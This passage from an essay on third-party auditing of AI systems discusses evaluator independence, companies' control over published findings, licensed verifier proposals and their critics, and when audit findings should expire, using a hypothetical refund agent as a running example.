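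Anthropic also said it was funding the work directly because the matter was urgent, and that long-term funding should come from pooled or government sources. It was talking to METR about evaluations that METR would pay for itself. That arrangement wouldn't end all doubts about METR's independence. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser, and others have questioned it because of METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

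Anthropic says its partnership with Accenture isn't exclusive and that it will work with other evaluators (ITPro, *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*). A second evaluator without the same commercial ties could examine some of the same evidence. If the two worked separately and both could publish, the second evaluation would serve as a back-check on the first.

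### Who decides what evaluators publish

Anthropic's Amodei promised in September that evaluators could publish their main findings without editorial control, and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence". Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as recently as 5 October both companies had sought strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position in talks with some evaluators had apparently changed.

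The companies worry that evaluators will learn trade secrets and could reveal them in a report or take them to a competitor. The risk is real because an evaluator may work with several developers. The companies discussed having employees watch the evaluators and preventing an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. However, the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. For instance, a description of how a company trained a model could help competitors and also explain why the model misbehaves.

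Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve whole reports. Its practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions.

A right to approve a report is more serious than a right to redact it. Suppose the retailer could block any audit that found a failure rate above 1%. A favourable report would be as accurate as before, but if no report appeared, customers couldn't tell whether the agent had failed its audit or never had one. Employers' silence in New York is ambiguous in the same way.

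Redaction is less of a problem if the company can't use it to remove conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Readers would then learn that evidence was missing, though not what it contained.

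Brundage and colleagues propose giving the public a summary or redacted audit report, and giving the full text to the board, the executives and in some cases a regulator. Transluce's agreement partly follows this model, but the full report goes only to a body within OpenAI's organisation. For the refund agent, a regulator could read about the 20 leaked addresses in detail, while the public version would give only their number. The public would depend on the regulator to notice if the summary was misleading.

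### Licensed verifiers and their critics

These arrangements are private agreements, and a company could end them or offer worse terms next year. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, wants a government-supervised market instead. As Scholl summarises the proposal, the government would set outcome-based safety standards and license independent verification organisations to check whether developers met them. Developers who chose to take part would gain partial protection from certain kinds of liability. A verifier that failed to enforce the standards could lose its licence.

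Freedman argues that this would separate technical questions about what an AI system does from political decisions about what to require of it. Verifiers could also revise their methods faster than a government could revise a law. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic have proposed something similar, but their private regulators could penalize developers without dropping them as clients.

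Scholl objects that the verifiers would have the same incentives as the rating agencies, which also had government approval. A strict verifier loses clients immediately, whereas a lenient one may face no penalty for years, and then only a small one. He notes that the accountants of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX paid a fine of $745,000. Customers may not insist on strict verifiers, because some of the harm from a dangerous AI system falls on other people. In Fault C, for example, the refund agent reveals addresses, and some of the harm falls on the people who live there rather than on the shop that bought the agent.

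Random assignment would stop developers from picking the most lenient verifier, but Scholl argues that it would also remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment suggests a partial answer, because auditors there couldn't compete for clients but could earn more in the second year by being accurate. A supervisor of AI audits could likewise give more work to verifiers whose findings held up when rechecked. This would work only for faults that a second examiner could identify reliably, and it would do little for rare disasters, which might not occur while a verifier's accuracy was being measured.

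Fathom acknowledges that the existing market is weak. In its account, the market lacks rules on independence, standards of practice, a reliable way to identify competent firms, and settled law on who pays if an approved system causes harm. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN argues in the same account that paying for an audit will always create a perception of bias, so accreditors have to supervise the auditors. Fathom and Scholl disagree about whether such supervision can overcome the pressure to please clients.

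Brundage and colleagues propose more constraints on the market, including an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the PCAOB. It would have government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a favourable auditor. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of the co-authors could gain from more auditing, since they include employees of Fathom, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and AIUC, although the paper notes that not every author endorses every claim.

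Some evidence suggests that supervising auditors helps. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, Lamoreaux (2016) studied auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States. He compared auditors in countries that let the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, inspect them with auditors in countries that didn't. Auditors subject to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business, and they reported more weaknesses in clients' controls. Because this wasn't an experiment, other differences between the two groups of countries may explain the results.

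The randomised experiment in Gujarat provides stronger evidence for combining random assignment, central payment and back-checks. Nobody has tested licensed AI verifiers or compared embedded evaluators with ordinary ones. A regulator could run a trial fairly cheaply by assigning auditors at random to half of a group of companies, then having a separate team repeat a sample of audits from both halves.

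### When a finding should expire

Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once their stated conditions no longer hold, so that someone who buys the refund agent in December can tell whether a September audit still applies.

For the refund agent's September audit, the conditions might be:

- The agent uses the same model, instructions and tools.
- The returns policy hasn't changed.
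- No more than 10% of conversations come from second-language customers.

The last condition is there because fault B's overall rate rises with the share of second-language customers. If those customers accounted for 10% of conversations, the rate would be double September's.

If the retailer rewords the agent's instructions every week, strict conditions would make a full audit expire before the auditor had finished writing it up. Brundage and colleagues suggest different schedules for different parts of an audit. An auditor could examine things that change slowly, such as how the company manages safety, at long intervals. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a review, and software would continuously monitor settings that change often.

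A small retest could keep the finding valid after a minor change. The auditor would read 500 random conversations, which would take five to ten hours. Faults A, B and C together affect about 1.5% of conversations, so the auditor should expect seven or eight failures. Suppose the finding lapses if there are 13 or more. If the failure rate hadn't changed, this would happen by chance about 4% of the time. If the rate had doubled to 3%, the retest would detect it about three-quarters of the time. However, the retest would be almost useless for fault C alone, and it couldn't reveal a new fault in the payments.

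Somebody also has to notice when a condition fails. If the retailer reports its own changes, it can delay reporting one that would make it lose a certificate, and it may not know that its supplier has replaced the model. The auditor could instead receive the agent's version and the name of the model that answered from every trace, along with a daily count of conversations by language. The auditor would also need a public page showing whether the finding still held, because otherwise the retailer could keep displaying the September result on its website after it had lapsed.
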